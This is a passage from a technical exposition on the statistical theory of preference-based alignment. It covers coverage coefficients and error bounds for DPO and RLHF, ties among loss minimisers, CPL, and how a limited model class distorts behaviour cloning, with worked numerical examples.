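Song and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 shows how this works for DPO. Write r* for the true reward, r̂ for the policy's implicit reward and π̂ for the policy that DPO returns. Let Δ(y) = r*(y) − r̂(y) be the reward error on response y, again leaving out the prompt. The theorem assumes global coverage with coefficient C, data from the reference model, and a small average squared error on those data:

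E_ref[ Δ² ] ≤ ε.

The first line of the proof turns the loss of value into a difference of reward errors:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[Δ] − E_π̂[Δ].

To see why, let Ĵ be the objective with the learned reward in place of the true one. The KL penalty is the same in both, so J(π) = Ĵ(π) + E_π[Δ] for every policy π. Subtracting this equation for π̂ from the one for π* gives the right-hand side above plus Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂). This extra term is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The DPO policy always maximises Ĵ, because the implicit reward is defined as the reward for which that policy is optimal.

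The second line draws y₁ from π* and y₂ from π̂, and uses the fact that an average is never larger than the root of the average square:

E[ Δ(y₁) − Δ(y₂) ] ≤ √( E[ (Δ(y₁) − Δ(y₂))² ] ).

Only the difference between the two errors appears, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined cancels.

So far the averages are over π* and π̂, and there are no data from either. The third line replaces both policies with the reference model. For any quantity f that is never negative,

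E_π[f] = Σ_y μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · f(y) ≤ C · E_μ[f].

This is the change of measure, and it is the only place where the proof uses coverage. It has to be applied to y₁ and again to y₂, so a factor of C² appears under the root:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √( C² · E_ref[ (Δ(y₁) − Δ(y₂))² ] ).

Finally, the average squared difference in Δ between two independent draws from the reference model is twice the variance of Δ, which is at most 2ε. This gives an error bound of C · √(2ε), or O(C√ε).

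The size of the dataset enters the error bound through ε. For a finite class of reward functions that contains the true one, Song and colleagues quote a bound of order κ² · log(|class|/δ)/N on the average squared error in reward differences. κ depends on the curvature of the logistic function and can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. Once a response wins almost every comparison, raising its reward further hardly changes the data, so large rewards are hard to measure.

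The factor C in the theorem is larger than necessary. The following rearrangement is not in the paper. Let c be the average of Δ under the reference model, subtract it from both terms in the first line, and bound each term separately before squaring. Each is then at most √(Cε), which gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · √(Cε).

In the earlier example with C = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, this lowers the allowed gap from order 10 to 0.63.

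The remaining √C cannot also be removed, as a simple case shows. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by 1 on a response that the reference model gives once in a thousand draws, and right on everything else. Its average squared error under the reference model is 0.001, but a policy that always gives this response has an average error of 1, which equals √(1,000 × 0.001).

Putting C under the square root also fits better with other results. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) proposes a template for sample-size bounds that multiplies coverage by the problem's complexity and divides by the squared gap. Since ε falls like 1/N, the rearranged bound needs N to grow like C/gap², as in the template, whereas C√ε would require C²/gap².

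### The size of the coefficient for text

If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.8, the full response has a probability of 0.8^100, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though every token is likely. A policy that always gives this response therefore has a coverage coefficient of about 5 × 10⁹. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with Song and colleagues' bound would then require ε near 4 × 10⁻²², ignoring constants.

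| Reference probability per token | Coefficient C for 100 tokens | ε for a gap of 0.1, from C√ε | ε for a gap of 0.1, from √(Cε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 38,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.8 | 5 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.5 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁶³ | 8 × 10⁻³³ |

If ε were simply 1/N, the row for 0.8 would require about 2 × 10²¹ comparisons under the original bound and 5 × 10¹¹ under the rearranged one. The factors κ² and log|class| would raise both numbers.

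The global coverage coefficient is even larger when every policy is allowed. Among M possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of 1/M or less, and some policy always gives that response. The coefficient is therefore at least M, and it equals M only if the reference model is uniform. For the 100-token responses counted earlier, M is about 10^470. A language model that gives every token positive probability satisfies the global condition, but the resulting bound is far larger than any possible difference in reward.

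These figures describe a policy that always repeats one exact wording. If a policy instead splits its probability equally among a million wordings, each with a reference probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, its coefficient falls to about 5,000. Real policies can usually phrase a good answer in many ways, so a coefficient computed from a single string can greatly overstate the coverage problem.

The KL penalty also limits how large the coefficient of the optimal policy can be. The formula for π* gives π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r*(y)/β)/Z, which is at most exp(2R/β) if rewards lie between −R and R. With R = 1, this bound is about 7.4 for β = 1 and about 5 × 10⁸ for β = 0.1. A strong penalty keeps the target close to the reference model, which makes coverage easier to achieve but leaves less room for improvement.

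The same limit applies to an RLHF policy if its reward model has bounded outputs, as reward models usually do after clipping or normalisation. Song and colleagues use boundedness to show that the policy stays within a fixed reverse KL of the reference model, which lets them prove their RLHF bound with the local coefficient instead of the global one. In the worst case this may not be much of an improvement. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the radius is 20, and a policy that produces the 100-token response 90% of the time is still inside it. DPO does not limit its implicit reward in this way, and its policy can produce responses that the reference model never gives.

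### Why an expert's own demonstrations are enough

In behaviour cloning, the data come from the policy that the learner has to match, so the comparison policy's coefficient is 1. The learned policy could still stray from the data, as the learner with the rarely tried actions did, but the demonstrations limit how often this happens.

The argument is short if neither the expert nor any candidate policy randomises. Suppose a candidate departs from the expert's response on a share p of prompts. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with all n demonstrations is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most |Π| · e^(−pn), and this equals δ when p = log(|Π|/δ)/n. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, each departure costs at most R. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

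J(π_expert) − J(π̂) ≤ R · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

provided that the expert is among the candidates.

This is the rate that Foster and colleagues obtain with logarithmic loss and shared parameters, for a deterministic expert and candidates that may randomise. If the policy has a separate set of rules Π_h for each step h, their bound becomes

H · R · log(max_h |Π_h|) / n,

which brings back the factor H.

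The bound has no coverage coefficient because the argument counts every departure from the demonstrations as a total loss. The bound is still useful because departures are rare under the expert's distribution, which also determines the expert's value. The learner does not need to estimate the reward, and the bound holds however badly the policy behaves after it leaves the demonstrations.

Matching the value of π_chosen needs no coverage condition either, though the rate may be slower because π_chosen randomises. But developers collect comparisons to get a policy better than the one that generated the responses. The optimal policy favours high-reward responses, which the data may seldom contain where the possible improvement is large.

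Keeping only the preferred responses does little to reduce this distance. When the responses in each pair are drawn independently from the reference model, selection can at most double a response's share, so using π_chosen as the data distribution can at most halve the optimal policy's coefficient. For a policy that always gives the 100-token response above, the coefficient could fall from 5 × 10⁹ to 2.5 × 10⁹ at best.

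### Coverage of pairs

Comparisons identify the reward difference between two responses only if a chain of comparisons links them, but rare responses do not need to be compared with each other directly. If two responses each have a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, independent sampling pairs them about once in 10¹⁹ comparisons. Each is far more likely to be compared with a common response, and one such comparison for each rare response completes the chain if the common responses are linked to each other. The factor C² in Song and colleagues' proof is therefore pessimistic, because it corresponds to how often rare responses are compared with other rare responses.

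Having a chain is enough to identify the rewards with unlimited data, but with finite data its length affects the error. Suppose raters make 900 comparisons among ten equally good responses, and the learner fits a separate reward to each response. Standard errors depend on how the comparisons are arranged:

| Arrangement | Comparisons per pair used | Standard error of a reward difference |
|---|---|---|
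| A single chain of ten responses | 100 on each of 9 pairs | 0.60 between the two ends |
| One response compared with each of the others | 100 on each of 9 pairs | 0.28 between two of the others |
| Every possible pair | 20 on each of 45 pairs | 0.20 between any two |

These are approximate values from the usual large-sample formula, not results from a paper. The chain and the hub use the same number of pairs and comparisons, but in the chain the errors of nine links add up.

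A graph's algebraic connectivity captures part of this difference in one number. It is zero when the graph is disconnected and small when only a weak link joins its parts. For the unweighted graphs above, it is about 0.1 for the chain, 1 for the hub and 10 for the complete graph. *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* uses this quantity, together with the largest number of responses that any one response is compared with, to bound how fast gradient descent converges on the DPO loss. The result assumes realizability, which holds, for example, when preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is linear in representations of the prompt and response. Poorly connected comparisons can therefore slow the optimiser as well as make the estimates noisier.

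When a dataset has one pair per prompt, each prompt's comparison graph is a single edge, and almost all possible responses are disconnected from it. The learner can infer something about those responses only from features that responses share. For instance, if the reward depended only on correctness and clarity, comparisons that vary each of these could determine the reward of an answer that no rater had seen. Coverage then requires the data to vary in all the relevant features, but not to contain every response.

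### A lower bound for every offline learner

The results so far are mostly upper bounds, which don't establish that the coverage factor is unavoidable. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that no offline algorithm can avoid it in the worst case.

According to Kim and colleagues, earlier lower bounds show that if the reference model rarely gives the best response, a learner that starts from it needs roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient to see that response at all. This applies even to a learner that can collect new data. The new result also describes how fast the error can fall once an offline learner has passed this threshold.

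It rests on the following assumptions. The learner receives n independent pairs of responses from the reference model, with labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The possible policies are those of the form

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( θ · φ(y) ),

where φ(y) is a known list of d features and θ a list of d weights. Realizability holds, so the optimal policy corresponds to some θ* in this class, whose size is at most R.

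Kim and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how much the features vary under the reference model with how much they vary under the optimal policy. Their coefficient is the smallest number by which the reference model's feature covariance matrix must be multiplied to be at least as large as the optimal policy's in every direction. It never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be much smaller, because responses with different wordings may have similar features. C_R is the largest value of this coefficient over all starting policies whose weights lie within distance R of θ*, measured by the sum of absolute differences.

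The theorem states that for every offline estimator there is a target on which, up to constants, the expected errors are at least

E[ Σ_i |θ̂_i − θ*_i| ] ≥ d · √(C_R/n),

E[ KL(π*‖π̂) ] ≥ min( C_R/n, 1/d² ).

The error in the weights grows in proportion to the dimension and the square root of coverage, and halving it takes four times as much data. In the KL bound, d appears only in the cap. If d = 10 and C_R is a million, the KL error is at least of order 0.001 after a billion comparisons, and 0.0001 after ten billion. With fewer than about 100 million comparisons, the bound stays at its cap of 0.01.

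The result depends somewhat on the norm used to measure distance between weights. For the Euclidean norm, the lower bound is √(d·C′/n), where C′ is the coverage coefficient for that norm. In the proof's example, C′ contains a factor of 1/d that cancels the d, so the bound does not grow with dimension. Kim and colleagues explain that the hardest starting policy for the Euclidean norm makes only one response difficult to learn about, whereas the hardest policy for the sum of absolute differences can make about d responses equally rare.

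The KL bound falls like C/n, while the upper bound from the change of measure falls like √(C/n). Both can be true because of the KL penalty in the objective. The loss of value is exactly β · KL(π̂‖π*), and near the optimum this depends on the square of the reward error, just as the height of a hill changes little close to its top. The change-of-measure proof covers large errors too and does not use this curvature. (The lower bound concerns the opposite direction of KL, but for two policies that are very close the directions nearly agree.)

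The hard case behind the theorem has one prompt and d responses, each with its own feature, so comparing two responses gives no direct information about a third. The possible targets are all close to uniform, while the reference model strongly favours one or a few responses. The cap is 1/d² because a learner that ignores the data and returns the uniform policy is already that close to any of the targets. With one feature for each of 10^470 possible texts, the KL bound would be practically zero. The theorem is informative for a moderate number of features. How large C_R would be for the features of a trained language model is a separate, empirical question.

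Within this setting, though, the bound applies to DPO, to RLHF with a fixed set of labels and to any other way of processing the same comparisons. Kim and colleagues also argue that it is tight, because an existing offline method has a matching upper bound on the KL error when the target is near-uniform. If the responses come from a different model, that model's coverage replaces C_R. An offline learner needs on the order of C_R/e² comparisons to reduce the error in the weights to e, whereas a learner that can get labels for its own new responses may incur the coverage factor only about log(1/e) times.

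## What happens to responses the data do not cover

In the sky example, A wins 75% of its comparisons with B. Even unlimited comparisons of these two responses only fix the ratio of π(A) to π(B) at three to one, leaving the probability of the couplet C undetermined. The table shows how bad the result can be if β = 1 and the reference model now gives each of the three responses a probability of one third.

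| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss | Reward of C that would make it optimal | Value if C's reward is −5 | Value if C's reward is 1.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.562 | −∞ | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) | 0.562 | 1.79 | −2.87 | 1.20 |
| (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) | 0.562 | 4.56 | −5.68 | 0.84 |

Here B's reward is 0, A's is log 3, and a policy's value is its average reward minus the KL penalty. Each of the three policies is best for some reward of C. More comparisons of A with B would provide no evidence about C's reward.

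With unlimited data, even a tiny share of comparisons involving C would be enough to determine the optimal policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum if the sampling distribution and the reference model both give every response positive probability. With a finite dataset, one rater's judgement can decide whether the model always writes couplets or never does. If we add a single record in which C beats B, the loss of a tabular policy keeps falling as C's probability approaches 1. If C loses that comparison instead, the policy moves towards (0.75, 0.25, 0).

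### The null space of the comparisons

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes such ties in general. Its method, CPL, is for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot arm, where raters compare short segments of behaviour. CPL assumes that raters prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose actions are closer to optimal. If the objective also rewards randomness, with weight α, the regret of action a in state s is −α · log π*(a | s). CPL therefore scores a segment by the discounted sum of α · log π(a | s) over its steps, puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits π by maximum likelihood. When both segments are single actions from the same state, this is DPO with a uniform reference model, as in the example above.

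The main theorem for Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) states that it recovers the optimal policy from an unbounded number of preferences, provided that raters follow the regret model and the policy is sufficiently expressive. At the minimum of the loss, the policy predicts the correct preference probability for every pair of segments. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so summing over a segment's last action removes it from the equation. Repeating this step shows that the learned and optimal policies agree on every action.

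The coverage assumption is in the words "every pair of segments". The theorem is stated only in terms of the number of preferences, and an example in the paper's appendix shows that the number alone is not enough. The example has one state and three actions, with comparisons only between the first two, which win equally often. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) have the same loss.

In the finite case, Hejna and colleagues turn each comparison into a row of a matrix X. In a one-step problem, the row has 1 for the preferred action, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The policy's predictions depend only on X · log π, so adding any vector u with X · u = 0 to the log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. These vectors form the null space of X.

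In the sky example, every row is (1, −1, 0) or (−1, 1, 0). Changing the probabilities from (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) to (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) changes the log-probabilities by (−2.30, −2.30, +0.47). The dot product of this change with every row is zero, because the first two entries are equal and cancel, and the third is multiplied by zero.

The null space is very large for text. Suppose a prompt has M possible responses and raters have compared two of them. In a tabular class, the comparisons determine at most one ratio, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one adds another equation. That leaves M − 2 quantities free, where M may be 10^470. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the same argument to DPO and related methods for language models, where possible prompt–response pairs vastly outnumber records. For a single record, *C2-DPO*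 (2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknown probabilities. The solutions form a line, which includes the limit where the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall to zero.

Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, which further enlarges the set of tied policies. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) study a dataset in which no response occurs in more than one pair and every response has its own parameter. The DPO loss then reaches its lower limit whenever each rejected response has zero probability and each chosen response has any positive probability. A policy could therefore minimise the loss while giving each chosen response a one-in-a-million probability and putting nearly all its probability on text that no rater has seen. Changing β doesn't help, because it affects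 how fast training approaches such a policy but not which policies minimise the loss.

### Breaking ties in favour of the data

Hejna and colleagues add a regulariser that favours actions in the dataset. It multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. For a one-step comparison with α = 1, the loss becomes

−log σ( log π(y_w) − λ · log π(y_l) ).

Lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount now raises the loss, because the two reductions no longer cancel. With λ = 0.5, the tied policies in the table have average losses of 0.76, 1.01 and 1.83, and the policy that never gives C has the lowest. More generally, Hejna and colleagues prove that if two comparisons have the same ordinary loss, the one whose segments are less likely under the policy has the higher regularised loss.

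In this example, the regulariser slightly distorts what the comparisons determined, because the policy with the lowest loss gives A a probability of about 0.77 instead of 0.75. That policy also gives C zero probability, even if C would have been the best answer, which is a form of the pessimism described earlier.

The 2023 experiments used six simulated manipulation tasks from MetaWorld, a robotics benchmark. Hejna and colleagues trained policies to a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 episodes from each and cut out 64-step segments. A separate model trained to 100% success, not people, supplied the preference labels. In the dense datasets, it labelled every pair of 2,500 segments. The sparse datasets had 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons.

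When the policy received the simulator's state directly, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons and did better still with dense ones. The main competing method, P-IQL, fits a reward to the comparisons and then applies offline reinforcement learning. With camera images as input, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied it on a fifth when comparisons were dense, and performed about as well as P-IQL when they were sparse. CPL also trained about 1.6 times as fast and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million for P-IQL.

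The dense datasets covered fewer states and actions, so their advantage can't have come from broader coverage. They did include comparisons between each segment and many others, which fits the earlier point that well-connected comparisons determine relative scores more accurately. But the experiments give little evidence about how much harm ties cause. On the one task where Hejna and colleagues varied λ, CPL generally did well at every value they tried. Supervised pretraining on the dataset, which should also keep a policy close to the data, helped in some cases and hurt in others.

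Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL with 100 or 500 human preferences on simulated walking and hopping robots, after training a separate model to extend these labels to more pairs. CPL scored 109 and P-IQL scored 89 on one hopping dataset, but on one walking dataset CPL scored 48 and P-IQL scored 72. They suggest that the labels for the walking dataset didn't follow the regret model, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

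### Counterexamples with an infinite penalty

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO is less safe than RLHF because policies RLHF would never return can tie for the lowest DPO loss. (PPO, proximal policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning algorithm they use for RLHF.) Their theorem states that every policy RLHF can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't find every policy that does so. They prove the second part with an example that has three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 has zero DPO loss. RLHF can't return this policy, because giving any probability to the third response makes the KL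 penalty infinite.

This difference depends on the exact zero in the reference model. In the table above, where the reference model is uniform, fitting a separate reward to each response would leave C's reward undetermined too, so RLHF could give C with almost any probability. Bounding the rewards narrows this range but may still leave it wide. If rewards must lie between −2 and 2, a reward model can fit the comparisons of A with B perfectly and still lead RLHF to give C anywhere from 1.4% to 93% of the time.

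Song and colleagues object that the counterexample requires enormous reward errors, because the implicit reward of the losing response is minus infinity under (0.1, 0, 0.9). A response that is certain to lose would also need an infinitely lower true reward, whereas most theorems assume bounded rewards. Song and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 avoids both problems. They prove that if global coverage fails, some policy has a value of minus infinity even though its average squared reward error on the reference model's responses is at most ε.

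The proof again uses three responses, with a reference model that never gives the third. Write π* for the optimal policy, which never gives it either. The bad policy is

π(y) = π*(y) · exp(−√ε / β)  for the two covered responses,

with the remaining probability on the third. Its implicit reward is too low by √ε on both covered responses, so the average squared error is exactly ε. In the original sky example, where π_ref(C) = 0, setting β = 1 and ε = 0.0001 gives probabilities of 0.743 for A, 0.248 for B and 0.010 for C. The fit is excellent, but log(π(C)/π_ref(C)) is infinite, so the KL penalty is infinite too.

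By comparison, the policy (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) requires a squared error of 0.84 by the same measure, and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) requires 10.4. Song and colleagues judge a policy by the level of its implicit rewards as well as the differences between them. They acknowledge that DPO training cannot ensure accuracy in both, since comparisons determine only differences, but argue that failure remains possible even under this favourable assumption.

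Proposition 4.2 covers identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss and doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. Here Song and colleagues assume that the policy exactly minimises the population loss within its class, with no fitting error. The loss again fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two covered responses, so some minimisers give the third response a positive probability and have a value of minus infinity. The proof gives the log of this ratio as p/β, where p is the probability that the first response wins. Averaging over both orders of the pair gives (p − ½)/β instead, but the conclusion still holds because neither formula fixes the total probability of the two responses.

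The infinite value in the sky example is less alarming than it looks. The policy writes a couplet once in a hundred answers, which lowers the average reward by at most about 1% of the range of possible rewards. The rest comes from the KL penalty, which is infinite only because the reference probability is exactly zero. Language models normally do not assign probabilities of exactly zero, as *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) also notes, because they compute probabilities with a softmax function. If the reference model gave C a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, C would add 0.18 to the penalty. At 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it would add 2.2.

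Another example by Song and colleagues is more relevant to language models because it works with positive probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives some response once in a hundred million draws, and the implicit reward is 100 too high for that response and correct for all others. The average squared error is 10⁻⁸ × 100², again 0.0001. But with β = 1, the error multiplies the response's weight by e^100, about 3 × 10⁴³, so the policy almost always gives that response. Song and colleagues use this construction to show that the forward KL from the reference model to a DPO policy can be arbitrarily large.

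This policy doesn't quite minimise the population loss, because raters would eventually compare the rare response and expose the error. But a million comparisons of responses from the reference model have only about a 2% chance of including it, and if they don't, the dataset contains no direct evidence of the error. In practice, the data then constrain a response with a tiny reference probability no more than one with zero probability.

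### Is global coverage necessary?

Song and colleagues conclude that global coverage is necessary for DPO to converge to the optimal policy, and sufficient given a small reward error (their Theorem 4.1). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim, stating that offline methods "require global coverage". It explains that good responses missing from the dataset provide no gradient, but the missing response in Song and colleagues' proof is one that the optimal policy never gives.

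The counterexample shows that a bad policy with a small reward error exists. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) call it "unclear" whether DPO could return that policy.

In a tabular class, the policy (0.743, 0.248, 0.010) minimises the DPO loss exactly because it keeps the ratio of A to B at three to one. An optimiser that returned an arbitrary minimiser could therefore return this policy.

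An ordinary training run would not move probability to C. Suppose the policy has a separate score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, so that a response with zero probability has a score of minus infinity. Training starts at the reference model, which gives C zero probability. Comparisons of A with B change only the scores of A and B, so C's probability stays at zero. Gradient descent ends at the optimal policy, (0.75, 0.25, 0), so DPO succeeds in this example even though global coverage fails.

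The propositions therefore show that if the reference model never gives some response, no theorem can guarantee a good value for every policy that fits the data well. They don't show that DPO fails whenever global coverage does, because that depends on which well-fitting policy training produces. A stronger necessity result would have to hold for every way of processing the comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but their lower bound concerns how well the data cover policies near the optimum, and global coverage is a much stronger condition.

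Global coverage is not always sufficient either. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case where the reference model is uniform but DPO lowers the average reward because the policy class is too small. This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, which assumes a small reward error and so excludes classes that can't fit the true reward.

### What decides between tied policies

When many policies minimise the loss, the result depends on where training starts and how it updates the policy. In the earlier example with a uniform reference model, each of the three responses has its own score, which starts at zero. Each record raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. Gradient descent therefore ends with scores of 0.55 for A and −0.55 for B, while C's score stays at 0.

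The resulting policy is (0.52, 0.17, 0.30). It would be optimal if C's reward were 0.55, halfway between those of A and B, but no rater has expressed that opinion. If C's true reward is −5, the policy's value is −1.03, which is better than the reference model's −1.30 but well below the best achievable value of 0.29.

Even the way one writes the policy affects the outcome. Only differences between scores matter in a softmax, so one of the three scores can stay fixed without changing which policies are available (apart from those with probabilities of exactly zero). Gradient descent then gives:

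| Score held fixed | Policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| None | (0.52, 0.17, 0.30) |
| A's | (0.43, 0.14, 0.43) |
| B's | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |

The data, the loss, the starting policy and the optimiser are the same in every row. If A's score stays fixed, training can only lower B's score, so C's probability rises.

The starting policy also matters. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and none of the scores is fixed. Training changes these probabilities to 0.21, 0.42 and 0.37. C gains although nobody has judged it, because B starts out much more likely than A and loses more probability than A gains. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) states more generally that if the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses falls during training, the lost probability must go to responses outside the dataset. It also reports confirming this shift empirically.

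Song and colleagues observed a similar shift in 2024, in a synthetic problem with 500 responses and no shared features. They drew 10,000 comparisons from half of the responses and trained with DPO. The average probability of the other half rose, although the comparisons contained no information about their rewards.

Plain gradient descent from a uniform policy could not have produced this result. Each update raises one score by exactly as much as it lowers another, so the average score of the compared responses stays constant. Because the exponential function is convex, spreading these scores around a constant average can only increase the sum of their exponentials, and the probability of the other responses would have to fall. The run must therefore have differed in some way, perhaps in its starting scores or optimiser. The Adam optimiser scales each parameter's step separately, so it need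 not keep the average constant. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, can change the score of a response that never appears in the data.

In a neural network the responses also share parameters, so an update that favours A usually changes C's probability directly. Suppose the network represents C exactly as it represents A and must give them equal scores. With a uniform reference model, the loss is then minimised only when A, B and C have probabilities (0.43, 0.14, 0.43). If the network represents C like B instead, the minimiser is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). Shared parameters make the minimiser unique in both cases, but it is right only if responses with similar representations also have similar rewards. When they do, DPO can correctly favour a good response that is absent from the data.

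In 2024, Xu and colleagues saw the opposite in a small test with eight prompts, eight responses and a neural network as the policy. They designated one response per prompt as the best and provided comparisons of only some pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was not the best. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but RLHF kept their probabilities low, which they attribute to RLHF's KL penalty on the policy's own samples.

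## What a limited model class does to the result

The features that a network shares between responses can determine how it treats a response that appears in no comparison. They also limit which policies training can reach. If training can't reach the best policy, methods that would have the same optimum without this limit can return different policies, even with unlimited data that cover every response.

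### When the class contains the target

Realizability means that the model class contains the object to be learned, and misspecification means that it does not. For a policy class Π, that object is usually the optimal policy π*. For a reward class, it is the true reward r*, up to a constant for each prompt. In DPO, policy realizability and reward realizability are equivalent, because r* is the implicit reward of some policy in Π exactly when Π contains π*.

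A tabular class meets the condition automatically, but no language model is close to tabular. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token responses, so a table for four prompts would need ten billion parameters, more than the 8 billion of Llama-3.1-8B. The policies that an 8-billion-parameter network can represent form a surface of at most 8 billion dimensions in the far larger space of all policies, so the network cannot represent most policies.

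A class with few parameters isn't necessarily misspecified, though. It only has to contain π*, and even a one-parameter class could do so for some reward functions. Lowering β can also move π* out of a class that contained it before, because a lower β puts π* further from the reference model.

The practical question is how much harm a near miss does, and the answer depends on how the training method measures the miss.

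### One target and two nearest policies

Suppose the target gives three responses probabilities of 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, and the class contains only a flat policy and a peaked one.

| Policy | Probabilities | Forward KL from the target | Reverse KL from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Peaked | (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 1.61 | 0.70 |

Behaviour cloning on samples from the target minimises forward KL, so it returns the flat policy. A method that minimises reverse KL, as the reinforcement learning step of RLHF does, returns the peaked one. If the class also contained the target, both methods would return it, because both divergences are zero there.

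The peaked policy almost never gives the third response, which makes up nearly half of the target. The flat policy gives the second response a third of the time, compared with once in a hundred under the target.

Which mistake is worse depends on the application. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, the target is the RLHF optimum for rewards of 3.90, 0 and 3.90. The expected reward minus the KL penalty is 2.81 for the peaked policy and 2.60 for the flat one. Someone who wanted the model to keep giving both good answers might still choose the flat policy, although it gives the bad answer far more often.

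DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF, but it fits the comparisons by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising a forward KL for each pair. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the flat policy has a DPO loss of 0.69 and the peaked one 1.55, so DPO selects the flat policy, as behaviour cloning does. But if more than about 74% of the comparisons are between the first two responses, DPO returns the peaked policy, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

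### Behaviour cloning and the length of the text

Foster and colleagues' length-independent bound for behaviour cloning assumes that the model class contains the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the dependence on length returns when the class does not contain the expert.

A small example, not from the paper, shows how a limited model class can affect the result. An expert has one fixed text for each prompt, and the model class contains only two policies. The mostly right policy reproduces the expert's text on 99% of prompts, but on the remaining 1% it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of only 0.1. The mostly wrong policy reproduces the expert's text on that 1%, but on all other prompts it gets the first token wrong with probability 0.8.

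| Policy | Matches the expert's text | Forward KL, 10 tokens | Forward KL, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 99% | 0.23 | 2.30 |
| Mostly wrong | 21% | 1.59 | 1.59 |

With 10-token texts, behaviour cloning returns the mostly right policy. With texts of 70 tokens or more, it returns the mostly wrong one, and more data makes this more certain. This happens because the log loss penalises the mostly right policy for every token of the rare texts, even though the policy has already failed on those texts after the first few tokens.

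Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(π, π_expert) = Σ_y ( √π(y) − √π_expert(y) )²,

averaged over prompts. It lies between 0 and 2, so a rare text can never contribute much, however improbable the policy makes it. In the example, D² is 0.02 for the mostly right policy and 1.09 for the mostly wrong one. The measure also has a direct meaning for rewards. If the reward of a text lies between 0 and 1, the learned policy's average reward is at most D below the expert's.

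When the class contains the expert, D² is at most 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ, regardless of the text's length. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best policy in the class has D² = ε² but cloning returns one with D² of order min(1, ε²H), where H is the number of tokens. If ε² is 0.0001 and a text has 1,000 tokens, the cloned policy's D² could be about 0.1 instead of 0.0001, which would raise the guaranteed limit on lost reward from 0.01 to about 0.32.

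Their upper bound shows that the damage is limited if no policy in the class gives any token less than 1/W of the expert's probability. Apart from terms that vanish with more data, D² is then at most of order

(H · log W / δ) · ε².

Without such a limit, cloning can fail completely. If a policy gives zero probability to even one recorded token, its loss is infinite, even if it is otherwise the best policy in the class.

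Two modifications improve the bound without changing its dependence on H. The first trains policies on several separate parts of the data and compares them on held-out records. This removes the factor 1/δ, which reflects unlucky datasets that contain too many of the rare texts. The second mixes a little of the expert's probability into each prediction during training, which replaces log W with log(Hn). It requires the expert's probabilities as well as its texts, so it suits a developer who is distilling one model into another but can't be used with a dataset of human choices, which doesn't contain those probabilities.

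An estimator from the statistics literature, the ρ-estimator, avoids the factor H altogether. It compares each candidate policy with every rival in the class. For each recorded text, let x be the candidate's probability divided by the rival's. The text then adds

(1 − √x) / (1 + √x)

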